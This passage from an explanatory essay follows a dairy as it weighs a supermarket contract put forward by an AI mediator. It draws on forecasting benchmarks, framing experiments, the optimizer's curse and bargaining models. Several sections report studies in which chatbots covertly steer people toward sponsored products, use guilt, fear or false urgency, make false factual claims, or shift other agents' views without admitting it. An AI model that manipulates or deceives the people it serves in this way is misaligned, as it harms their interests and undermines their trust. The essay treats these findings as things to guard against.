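The dairy faces the same danger. If the supermarket's sales were just above the threshold in December, it could save 100,000 euros by ending a promotion early. Even an honest forecast based on the past ten years would miss this, because the supermarket had no bonus to avoid in those years. Courts may not help. Charles River Associates' *Earnouts in M&A* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, recently confirmed that an earn-out's written terms decide the outcome and that courts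 won't redistribute the risk afterwards. The dairy should ask for a target that the supermarket can't easily influence, or for a clause requiring a minimum level of promotion.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

The dairy could ask an AI system for a second forecast. On general questions, the best systems now do about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck.

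The choice of system still matters. A team of all 274 bots in the contest trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

ForecastBench, another test, takes questions from prediction markets and public databases. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a perfect forecast scores 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

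Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that a database can settle many of the benchmark's questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record. It says its clients ask about new situations with little data. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dairy's question looks more like its clients' questions, because how well one supermarket's milk will sell depends on plans and figures that an outside system can't see.

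The dairy also needs a *conditional* forecast of how likely sales are to pass the threshold if it signs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

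A forecaster can also answer the conditional question correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know about cause and effect. Suppose shops with an exclusive local supplier usually pass their sales targets. This may be because exclusivity attracts customers, or because the supermarket makes such contracts only where sales are already rising. In the second case, signing wouldn't improve the dairy's chances. Researchers at the institute are testing how well AI systems handle this difference by having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game that can be restarted from the same point with one thing changed.

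### Getting a better forecast

An independent forecast must come from someone who doesn't profit if the dairy signs, and it must answer a question the dairy wrote itself. In the example with strong and weak demand, a forecaster who could predict which would occur would be worth up to 7,500 euros to the dairy, the amount it would gain on average by signing only when demand was strong. A general forecaster without access to the supermarket's data might be worth very little. The dairy should therefore ask the supermarket for monthly sales by shop and give them to the forecaster.

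When several forecasters reply, the dairy should ask for their evidence as well as their numbers. Mongin describes a case where averaging the numbers would fail badly. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball thinks the other person probably didn't, and so gives "even" a 10% chance. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but an observer who knows how they reason can tell that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

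A track record can show whether a forecaster deserves trust. The *Brier score* is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is p but reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

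The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when r equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting their actual belief, which makes the score a *proper scoring rule*. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 40% would do best by reporting 0%.

Detecting a biased mediator takes a fair number of forecasts. If it gave each of 25 unrelated bonuses a 60% chance of paying out, about 15 should pay out. If the true chance was 40%, about 10 would, and accurate 60% forecasts would produce a result that low only a few times in a hundred. A good score on public questions is weaker evidence about a mediator that earns money from the dairy's answer, because it had no incentive to shade those forecasts.

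### Making a wrong forecast expensive

The dairy could insist that the company running the mediator pay a fine proportional to the mediator's Brier score. But a small lie may be enough, and it would barely raise the expected fine. If the mediator's actual estimate is 40% and it reports 46%, its expected score rises by only 0.06², or 0.0036. To outweigh a fee of 3,000 euros, the fine would have to be more than 830,000 euros times the score.

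A stake in the outcome works better. Suppose the company keeps its 3,000-euro fee but gives 5,500 to charity if the dairy signs and the bonus doesn't pay out:

| Chance of the bonus | Company's expected profit from a signature |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1,400 |
| 40% | −300 |
| 60% | +800 |

Like the dairy, the company now gains from a signature only if the chance is above about 45%. It can still report any figure, but it no longer profits from persuading the dairy to sign a losing contract. The arrangement fails if the supermarket secretly refunds the donations. The company can also use the arrangement to closely estimate the dairy's break-even probability, which the dairy would rather hide from the supermarket.

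### Needing no forecast at all

The easiest remedy is to test the whole plausible range. Ten years of sales figures are a small sample, so the dairy might consider anything from 25% to 55% plausible. Across that range, the contract's result would run from a loss of 20,000 euros to a gain of 10,000. If the entire range lay above the break-even point of 45%, the dairy could sign without settling on a figure, and if it lay below, it could refuse. Because the range includes 45%, the dairy has to rely on its best estimate, get more information or change the terms.

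Changing the terms also tests whether the supermarket believes the forecast. A bonus of 100,000 at a 60% chance costs the supermarket 60,000 on average, so if it believes in the 60%, it should be glad to pay a smaller sum for certain:

| Terms | Break-even probability | Dairy's gain at 40% | Dairy's gain at 60% | Cost to the supermarket at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 100,000 | 45% | −5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
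| 30,000 fixed and a bonus of 40,000 | 37.5% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| 50,000 fixed | None | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

With the fixed sum, the dairy gains 5,000 euros regardless of sales, and the supermarket no longer has a reason to keep sales below the threshold. If the 60% forecast was right, the dairy gives up 10,000 euros of expected income.

If the supermarket refuses the swap, the dairy should lower its estimate somewhat, but a refusal doesn't prove that the forecast was false. The supermarket might be short of cash when sales are poor, and so prefer a bonus that it pays only in good years. The version with 30,000 fixed partly addresses this concern, because it costs the supermarket 20,000 less in a poor year than the full fixed sum. If the supermarket rejects that too and offers no new evidence about its sales, the dairy should rely on its own 40% estimate and sell to the wholesaler.

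## Keeping the presentation from changing the verdict

Using its own 40% estimate for the bonus, the dairy values the supermarket's contract at 395,000 euros, which is 5,000 less than it would get from the wholesaler, so it should refuse. But the mediator also describes the contract, and a change in wording can lead the dairy to accept the same terms.

### The same contract in two descriptions

If the dairy treats the shortfall penalty as a fixed cost of 15,000 euros, its average, the contract is worth 455,000 with the bonus and 355,000 without it. Suppose also that the dairy could earn 350,000 by making cheese, and that it opened the talks by asking for 44 cents a litre while the supermarket offered 36. Every description below is then accurate, but those on the right make signing more attractive:

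| | Favours refusing | Favours signing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | "Counting from 355,000, the wholesaler adds a certain 45,000. The contract has a 40% chance of adding 100,000." | "Counting from 455,000, the wholesaler costs you a certain 55,000. The contract has a 40% chance of costing you nothing." |
| Anchor | "You asked for 44 cents and would get 40." | "The supermarket offered 36 cents and would now pay 40." |
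| Contrast option | "You can choose the contract or the wholesaler." | "You can choose the contract, the same contract with a smaller bonus, or the wholesaler." |
| Baseline | "The contract earns 5,000 less than the wholesaler." | "The contract earns 45,000 more than cheese." |

The first row works because most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss. The wholesaler is 5,000 euros better in both descriptions, but the second makes the gamble tempting. Negotiators usually get the opposite advice, to describe an offer as a gain, because in most disputes settling is the safe choice and holding out is the gamble, whereas the dairy would be gambling by signing.

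An *anchor* is a number that shifts later judgements towards it. Forty cents looks generous to someone who has been thinking about 36. Anchors probably do most harm where the dairy is unsure of a value, such as the cost of losing the village shops, and least where it has a bill to check.

A contrast option, or *decoy*, is an option that nobody should choose. The version with the smaller bonus is plainly worse than the contract, which may make the contract look better in the harder comparison with the wholesaler. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites research in which decoys shifted people's choices by 20 to 30%, and other work that found the effect in language models.

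A false baseline, such as the cheese, replaces the fallback with something worse. A sense of ownership can also move the baseline. *Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) describes an experiment in which people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A mediator that says "your bonus" before the dairy has signed may make refusing feel like giving something up.

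### Framing experiments

Wording the same outcomes as gains or losses can greatly change which option people choose. In one problem that Neale and Bazerman report, a car company may have to close three plants and cut 6,000 jobs. One plan would save one plant and 2,000 jobs for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all the plants and jobs and a two-thirds chance of saving none. About 76% of managers chose the certain plan when they read how many jobs each plan would save, but only 22% did when they read how many it would lose.

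Neale and Bazerman also tested the wording in a 1985 experiment in which participants played union and management negotiators bargaining over five issues. Half learned that any concession from their opening offer would be a loss to the people they represented, and the rest learned that any improvement on the current contract would be a gain. Those given the loss wording conceded less and reached fewer agreements, while those given the gain wording thought their agreements were fairer.

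In another experiment, negotiators traded refrigerators. A seller with an $8,000 sale and $2,000 in expenses could aim to raise the $6,000 profit or to cut the expenses, and the two goals are equivalent. Negotiators told to maximise profit conceded more and closed significantly more deals than those told to minimise expenses. They earned more in total but less per deal. By 1997, several other teams had also found that negotiators concede more when outcomes are worded as gains.

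The wording affects language models too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models risky choices worded as gains and as losses. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording.

The dairy's delegate faces a task closer to the one in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), where seven models advised people on 240 decisions about treatments, investments, careers and consumer claims. Each question had two versions, one giving the chance of success and the other the matching chance of failure. The models could advise yes, no or uncertain, and their advice differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for the most consistent model to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

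Almost all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6% of all cases switched between yes and no. Most often, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success but advised against when it read the chance of failure. A delegate might therefore be undecided about "a 40% chance of the bonus" but advise against "a 60% chance of no bonus".

The effect may depend on the task. In auctions with AI bidders, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that changing the gain and loss wording had noisy effects and mostly made the bidding worse. Describing the bidders' incentives and what they would receive in each case was more useful.

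### How AI systems persuade people

A mediator that talks to the dairy can do more than choose a wording. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored:

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one |
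|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

The difference between the persuasive chatbot with and without labels is small enough to be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 15% of people reported any steering.

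The models almost always praised the sponsored books, but praise didn't predict which conversations would succeed. The best predictors were warnings about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the success. Still, the dairy should look closely at how the mediator describes the wholesaler. If the mediator gives the supermarket a page and the wholesaler one line about late payment, the dairy has reason to be suspicious.

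The steering may have done these readers little harm, since many books can suit the same person. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The dairy might feel just as content even though it would lose 5,000 euros on average.

Facts seem to persuade people better than psychological tricks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Extra persuasion training raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point on a 100-point scale. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52% more than a written message did.

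The facts were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The dairy should ask for the pitch in writing and verify every claim that would change one of its figures.

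Looking for manipulative phrases is a weaker defence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In discussions of public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency or similar tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet it was about equally persuasive in both cases.

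Akbulut and colleagues also had people divide money between a steady fund and a risky one. People who initially preferred the fund that wasn't being promoted switched more often after talking to the model than after reading one-sided information cards. On health supplements, however, the model without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing opinions. The dairy's contract is more like the investment task, but the dairy has more at stake and more time to check.

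### Anchored and persuaded delegates

An opening figure can sway an AI delegate, even though the delegate doesn't get tired or flattered. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a Salesforce study, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bargain over ten terms of a car purchase. In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price either side proposed was a good predictor of the final price, while how much the buyer and seller cared about price was a poor one.

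This is only a correlation, since an agent that opens high might also bargain harder. But *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) deliberately changed the seller's opening price. For one apartment, a seller that opened at $2,550 settled for $2,150, and one that opened at $2,850 got $2,400. Across 50 selected cases, GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller used an anchor, yet 32 of them were more satisfied. In the apartment example, the buyer facing the higher opening price got $450 off instead of $400, which may explain why the worse deal could feel better. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

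Who makes the first offer also matters. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, the opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.911 when the buyer made the first offer and a weaker correlation when the seller did. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lower when the buyer opened.

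Anchoring a delegate changes the terms it negotiates, so the dairy's check still works on those terms. If the supermarket's 36 cents had pulled the final price down from 41 cents to 40, the contract would be worth 10,000 euros less, and the dairy's table would show this. But it wouldn't show that 41 cents had been possible. The dairy can use the table to set an opening price and have its delegate make the first offer at that price.

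Better instructions may not be enough. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

A delegate can also pick up an opinion from other agents. Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Meet*, describe 4,400 simulations that Salesforce ran in networks of 18 to 42 agents. A single agent promoting a position could shift a whole network, because the agents it persuaded repeated its argument. According to *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), agents that spread a persuader's position had usually already moved a long way towards it. In the Salesforce simulations, agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages, although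 separate questions showed that their views had moved. The dairy therefore can't rely on its delegate's messages to reveal that the delegate has been persuaded.

Layout and pictures can also affect AI agents' choices. Venkit and colleagues report that images made AI sales agents about 17% more persuasive to AI buyers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites a test in which shopping agents picked a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites another test in which ratings, product order and short prompts to buy predictably shifted agents' choices.

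### Why the mediator should still explain the deal

The mediator should be allowed to describe its proposal. The dairy found the shortfall penalty on page 31, and only later noticed that warm deliveries could trigger it. A good mediator would have put the penalty and that trigger on the first page.

Saying nothing about reference points wouldn't be neutral either, because parties bring their own. Neale and Bazerman give the example of workers who earn $15 an hour, demand $4 more and are offered $2 more. The workers can see the offer as a gain of $2 over their wage or a loss of $2 from their demand. If refusing would leave them at $15, a mediator that points this out may keep them from rejecting a good deal.

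Neale and Bazerman go further and suggest that a manager settling a dispute meet each side separately and present the deal to each as a gain. An AI mediator that talks to both sides in private could easily do this. It helps a party decide if the gain is measured against the party's real fallback, but the comparison with cheese makes a losing contract look profitable.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The dairy can apply a similar distinction by asking which number in its table, if any, a remark changes. "The supermarket can collect the milk" changes the transport row, but "Chances like this are rare" changes nothing unless the mediator can show what the wholesaler would pay next year. If the dairy changes its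 mind when no number has changed, the presentation is probably the reason.

This test can miss a one-sided choice of true facts or a slanted forecast, because either can change the numbers too. The dairy therefore also has to ask what the mediator left out.

### Four precautions

The dairy should score the bare terms before it reads the pitch. It can have one copy of a model extract the terms as plain text, without adjectives, pictures or a history of the talks, and then score them with its own table. As with the fallback, it should change a figure afterwards only if it records the new fact that prompted the change. The evidence for scoring first is mostly indirect, but wording can't affect a sum the dairy has already done. Wording can still affect the estimates that go into the sum, so the dairy should settle those before reading the pitch too.

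The next precaution is to restate the deal beside the written fallback, with every outcome and its probability:

> "If we sign, we have a 40% chance of 455,000 euros and a 60% chance of 355,000. If we refuse, we get 400,000."

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this by giving models the chances of both success and failure. The share of cases in which the wording changed the advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about as often as a model changed its answer when it got the same question twice. Telling the models to look past the wording lowered the share only to 22.8%. The test covered three models and 32 scenarios, and measured whether the advice was consistent, not whether it was right. It also didn't include a fallback, though adding one should help against false baselines.

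If the mediator recommends signing, the dairy can also ask it, or preferably a separate model, for the best argument for the wholesaler. A similar exercise made the MBA students in Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment much less biased. But the opposing argument can overcorrect. In the Salesforce networks, counterarguments moved agents more per exposure than arguments in favour did. The dairy should use the opposing argument to find figures that need checking and then recalculate, rather than judge which argument sounds better.

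Finally, the dairy can wait before it signs. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the change in opinion remained. Suppose a pitch raised the dairy's valuation of the contract by 10,000 euros, and this increase faded at the same rate. The dairy would value the contract at 405,000 euros on the first day and about 399,000 a month later, just low enough to refuse. If the pitch had added 15,000 euros, the dairy would still sign after waiting a month.

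Opinions about milk contracts may fade at a different rate from political opinions, and the supermarket may not wait a month. If it allows only a day, the dairy could have someone who hasn't seen the pitch score the contract again.

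## Proposals selected because they pass the check

After the dairy refuses the contract, the mediator looks for better terms. The dairy has shared its weights, so the mediator ranks 100 new drafts by how well they seem to suit the dairy and sends the top one. The dairy scores this draft with its own table and finds a gain of 50,000 euros, more than any earlier version offered. But the best of 100 drafts could easily appear to offer a gain that large even if none was better than selling to the wholesaler.

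### The optimizer's curse

Suppose every draft is worth exactly as much as the fallback, and the dairy's table misjudges each one by a random amount. The errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. About half of the drafts then appear to gain and half to lose, so the table is right on average. The mediator, however, picks the draft with the largest error in its favour. According to a table by Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average. The chosen draft therefore appears to gain

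2.51 × 20,000 ≈ 50,000 euros.

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. The dairy overestimated its fallback in the same way when it took the highest of three rough figures.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen draft's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen draft's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best draft, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best draft's estimate does, and for the best draft that difference is zero on average.

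The overestimate grows with the number of drafts, but more and more slowly:

| Drafts compared | Best estimate, in standard deviations | Apparent gain in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 77,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 97,000 |

The last two rows use figures from DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*.

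These figures assume that the errors are independent. Shared errors weaken the curse, as Smith and Winkler illustrate with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. The chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if both estimates are always high or low together, so in that case there is no bias.

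Drafts scored with the same table share some of its errors. Suppose a contract has ten issues with five equally good options each, and the table's 50 entries have independent errors. A mediator can pick the most overvalued option on every issue. If package errors have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, the highest-scoring of the nearly ten million packages appears to gain about 74,000 euros. If each package instead had its own independent error of the same size, the highest-scoring one would appear to gain about 106,000 euros.

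The overestimate is also smaller when the drafts truly differ in value. If three drafts are equally good, the one that looks best is overvalued by about 17,000 euros on average. If they are really 20,000 euros apart, the overestimate falls to about 11,000, and the draft that looks best is truly the best 73% of the time. If they are 40,000 apart, the overestimate is about 4,000. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their original paper, whose results for such cases were far too optimistic because of a simulation error.

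The mediator can cause a similar problem without knowing the dairy's weights. If it sends one draft after another until the dairy accepts, the dairy's errors determine which draft is accepted. Suppose every draft would really lose the dairy 20,000 euros, and the dairy's errors are independent from draft to draft. If each draft has a 16% chance of passing the check by mistake, there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten will pass. On average, a draft that passes appears to gain the dairy about 10,500 euros.

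The dairy should therefore ask how many drafts the mediator considered and how it chose among them. If the mediator had picked the draft with the shortest route for the supermarket's lorries, and the dairy's errors were unrelated to routes, the dairy's score would need no correction.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. If true gains and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

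revised gain = α × apparent gain + (1 − α) × typical gain,

where

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true gains)²).

Suppose the dairy's experience suggests that a draft typically loses 5,000 euros compared with the fallback, and that true gains have a standard deviation of 10,000. With errors of 20,000, α is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. An apparent gain of 50,000 euros shrinks to

0.2 × 50,000 + 0.8 × (−5,000) = 6,000 euros,

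and the dairy should still sign. If a typical draft lost 15,000, the result would be −2,000, and it should refuse.

The dairy can turn this into a margin that every proposal has to clear. The revised gain is positive only if the apparent gain exceeds the typical loss multiplied by the squared ratio of the two spreads:

| Spread of errors | Margin if a typical draft loses 5,000 | Margin if a typical draft loses 15,000 |
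|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |

Halving the errors cuts the margin by three quarters, so more careful valuation lets the dairy accept more deals. If a typical draft is exactly as good as the fallback, the margin is zero, and shrinking the estimated gain makes it smaller but never changes its sign.

The number of drafts doesn't appear in the formula. If the dairy's figures are right, the best of 100 drafts appears to gain about 51,000 euros but really gains about 6,000. The best of 10,000 appears to gain about 81,000 but really gains about 12,000. The overestimate grows from 45,000 to 69,000 euros, but the larger search also finds a better contract.

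A dairy that doesn't know what drafts are usually worth could instead set its margin by the number of drafts. For example, it could choose a margin that the best draft would have only a 5% chance of clearing if all the drafts were worth the same as the fallback. With errors of 20,000 euros, this margin is about 33,000 euros for one draft, 51,000 for ten and 66,000 for 100. The drawback is that high margins also reject good contracts. With 100 drafts, a contract that would really gain 40,000 euros has only about a 10% chance of clearing the margin.

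### Why uncertain terms come out on top

Selection also favours the drafts that the dairy is worst at valuing, because they have the largest errors. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities that were equally good on average, but half had estimates with errors four times as large as the rest. The highest estimate belonged to one of these uncertain charities 93% of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Picking the highest estimate among the other charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking the estimates before choosing did slightly better than that.

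The dairy might have to choose between a simple draft that appears to gain it 30,000 euros, with an error of 10,000, and a complicated one that appears to gain it 50,000, with an error of 40,000. If true gains have a standard deviation of 20,000 and a typical gain is zero, α is 0.8 for the simple draft and 0.2 for the complicated one. The revised gains are 24,000 and 10,000, so the simple draft is better.

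In practice, nobody can observe the two spreads directly. The dairy could have two employees value the same old drafts separately. If their figures differ with a standard deviation of about 28,000 euros, and their errors are independent, each employee's error has a standard deviation of 28,000/√2, or about 20,000. If one employee's figures for the different drafts have a standard deviation of 22,400, the true gains have one of about

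√(22,400² − 20,000²) ≈ 10,000 euros.

This misses any mistake that both employees make, such as relying on the same sales forecast.

The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, according to titotal, but it does discount weak evidence. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because that estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. The dairy could likewise discount clauses whose value it can barely estimate. If it also applied a full correction for the curse, it would count part of the same problem twice.

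A fresh valuation needs fewer assumptions. Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe how companies that run many online experiments overestimate the effects of winning changes when they use the same experiments to choose and measure them. Running the same table again would reproduce its errors, so the dairy could get a new transport quote for its chosen draft and ask a forecaster who hasn't seen the first estimate to estimate the bonus again. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the new valuation is right on average, however many drafts the mediator searched.

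### Finding the fallback in seven answers

A proposer that works for the supermarket may look for the cheapest contract the dairy will sign. It can find that contract by asking whether the dairy would accept various proposals, even if the dairy never reveals its fallback value.

Suppose the supermarket knows only that the dairy's fallback is worth between 340,000 and 468,000 euros, a range of 128,000. Its agent asks each time about a contract in the middle of the remaining range, and the dairy answers honestly:

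| Contract's worth to the dairy | Dairy's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 404,000 | Yes | 340,000 to 404,000 |
| 372,000 | No | 372,000 to 404,000 |
| 388,000 | No | 388,000 to 404,000 |
| 396,000 | No | 396,000 to 404,000 |
| 400,000 | No | 400,000 to 404,000 |
| 402,000 | Yes | 400,000 to 402,000 |
| 401,000 | Yes | 400,000 to 401,000 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers reduce it to 128,000/2⁷ = 1,000 euros. The supermarket can now offer 401,000, and the dairy's check will pass with a gain of 1,000. If the supermarket would have paid up to 440,000, it gains 39,000.

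The supermarket doesn't need to know what the contract's other terms are worth to the dairy, because it can keep them fixed and adjust only the payment until the dairy's answer changes.

A gain this small is also hard to trust. If the dairy's valuation has an error of 20,000 euros, a contract that appears to gain 1,000 has about a 48% chance of being worse than the fallback, even before allowing for uncertainty about the fallback.

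### Biased intermediaries

A mediator may favour one side without working for it. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) models an intermediary who earns a percentage of the sale price, as estate agents do, and therefore prefers high prices. A seller and a buyer each place either a low or a high value on an object, and neither knows the other's value. The intermediary proposes one price, which she can't commit to in advance, and the two trade only if both accept it.

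Yamaguchi assumes that both parties accept any price that leaves them no worse off, which is almost the dairy's rule. When a trade is worthwhile, the intermediary proposes either the most a low-value buyer would pay or the most a high-value buyer would pay, because a price in between would only reduce her commission. A low-value buyer therefore never gains, and a high-value buyer gains only at the lower price. By the same logic, an intermediary who favoured the supermarket would propose only prices at which some type of dairy just breaks even.

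Even so, a biased intermediary can be better than none. Take these values:

| | Low value | High value | Chance of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 10 | 30 | 20% |
| Buyer | 20 | 70 | 25% |

If every worthwhile trade took place, the buyer and seller would gain 20 between them on average. A seller who makes the offer always asks for 70, because a 25% chance of a profit of 60 is better than a certain profit of 10. Low-value buyers then never trade, and the total gain falls to 14.

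An intermediary with a tiny commission can do better if the parties first report their values through a neutral channel that recommends a price to her. Unlike the seller, she doesn't know whether he would accept 20, and she earns nothing if the sale fails, so she may have reason to propose the lower price. In the best case, the total gain is about 19.2. The buyer gains 10 on average, compared with nothing when the seller makes the offer. But if commissions make the buyer's total payment more than about 29% higher than what the seller receives, the intermediary always proposes the high price, and the advantage disappears.

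An unbiased intermediary would do better still. The dairy should find out how the mediator earns money, but it needn't walk away just because the mediator has an interest in the terms.

### Project Deal and unnoticed differences

People may not notice when someone else could have got them a better deal. Anthropic's Project Deal tested this with real goods in a marketplace where Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. Each employee had a $100 budget, and Claude learned what to trade, and at what prices, from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes.

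Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same employees and goods. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and the employees learned which one only after filling in a survey about all four.

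| What Anthropic compared | Result for Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher |
| Selling price, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher |
| Buying price, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, which may be due to chance |

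The median price was 12 dollars, so these differences were sizeable. One lab-grown ruby sold for 65 dollars with Opus and 35 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not clearly change prices or the chance of a sale.

The employees' ratings hardly reflected any of this. Their fairness scores averaged 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus deals, but the difference could be due to chance.

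Anthropic also asked people to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales they ended up with. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have happened about a third of the time. This is weak evidence that they noticed the difference, but with so few people, a real preference for the Opus bundles could easily have gone undetected.

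The fairness ratings are more informative, though they measure something else. The seller of the folding bike could think 38 dollars was fair without knowing that Opus would have sold it for 65. The participants could compare four outcomes, whereas the dairy normally sees only one. They were also volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and they might judge a deal more carefully if a year's income depended on it.

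Project Deal didn't measure fallbacks. It recorded the lowest prices sellers said they would accept, but didn't test whether they would have kept an item rather than sell it for less. The results show that the stronger model got better prices, but not how many deals left someone worse off than no deal. A seller who got a lower price may still have gained from every sale.

### Protecting a share of the gain

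The dairy can limit what a proposer learns by agreeing to only a few rounds. Take the most extreme case, a single final offer. If the supermarket would pay up to 440,000 euros and considers every fallback value between 340,000 and 468,000 equally likely, its best offer is 390,000. Averaged over all those fallback values, the two procedures compare as follows:

| | One final offer | Seven honest answers, then an offer |
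|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 39% | 78% |
| Average gain for the dairy | 9,800 | 400 |
| Average gain for the supermarket | 19,500 | 38,700 |

The single offer is much better for the dairy on average, but it loses half of the worthwhile deals and a quarter of the combined gains. A dairy with a fallback of 400,000 would refuse the 390,000 and miss the contract worth 401,000. Some losses like this are unavoidable when each side's value is private.

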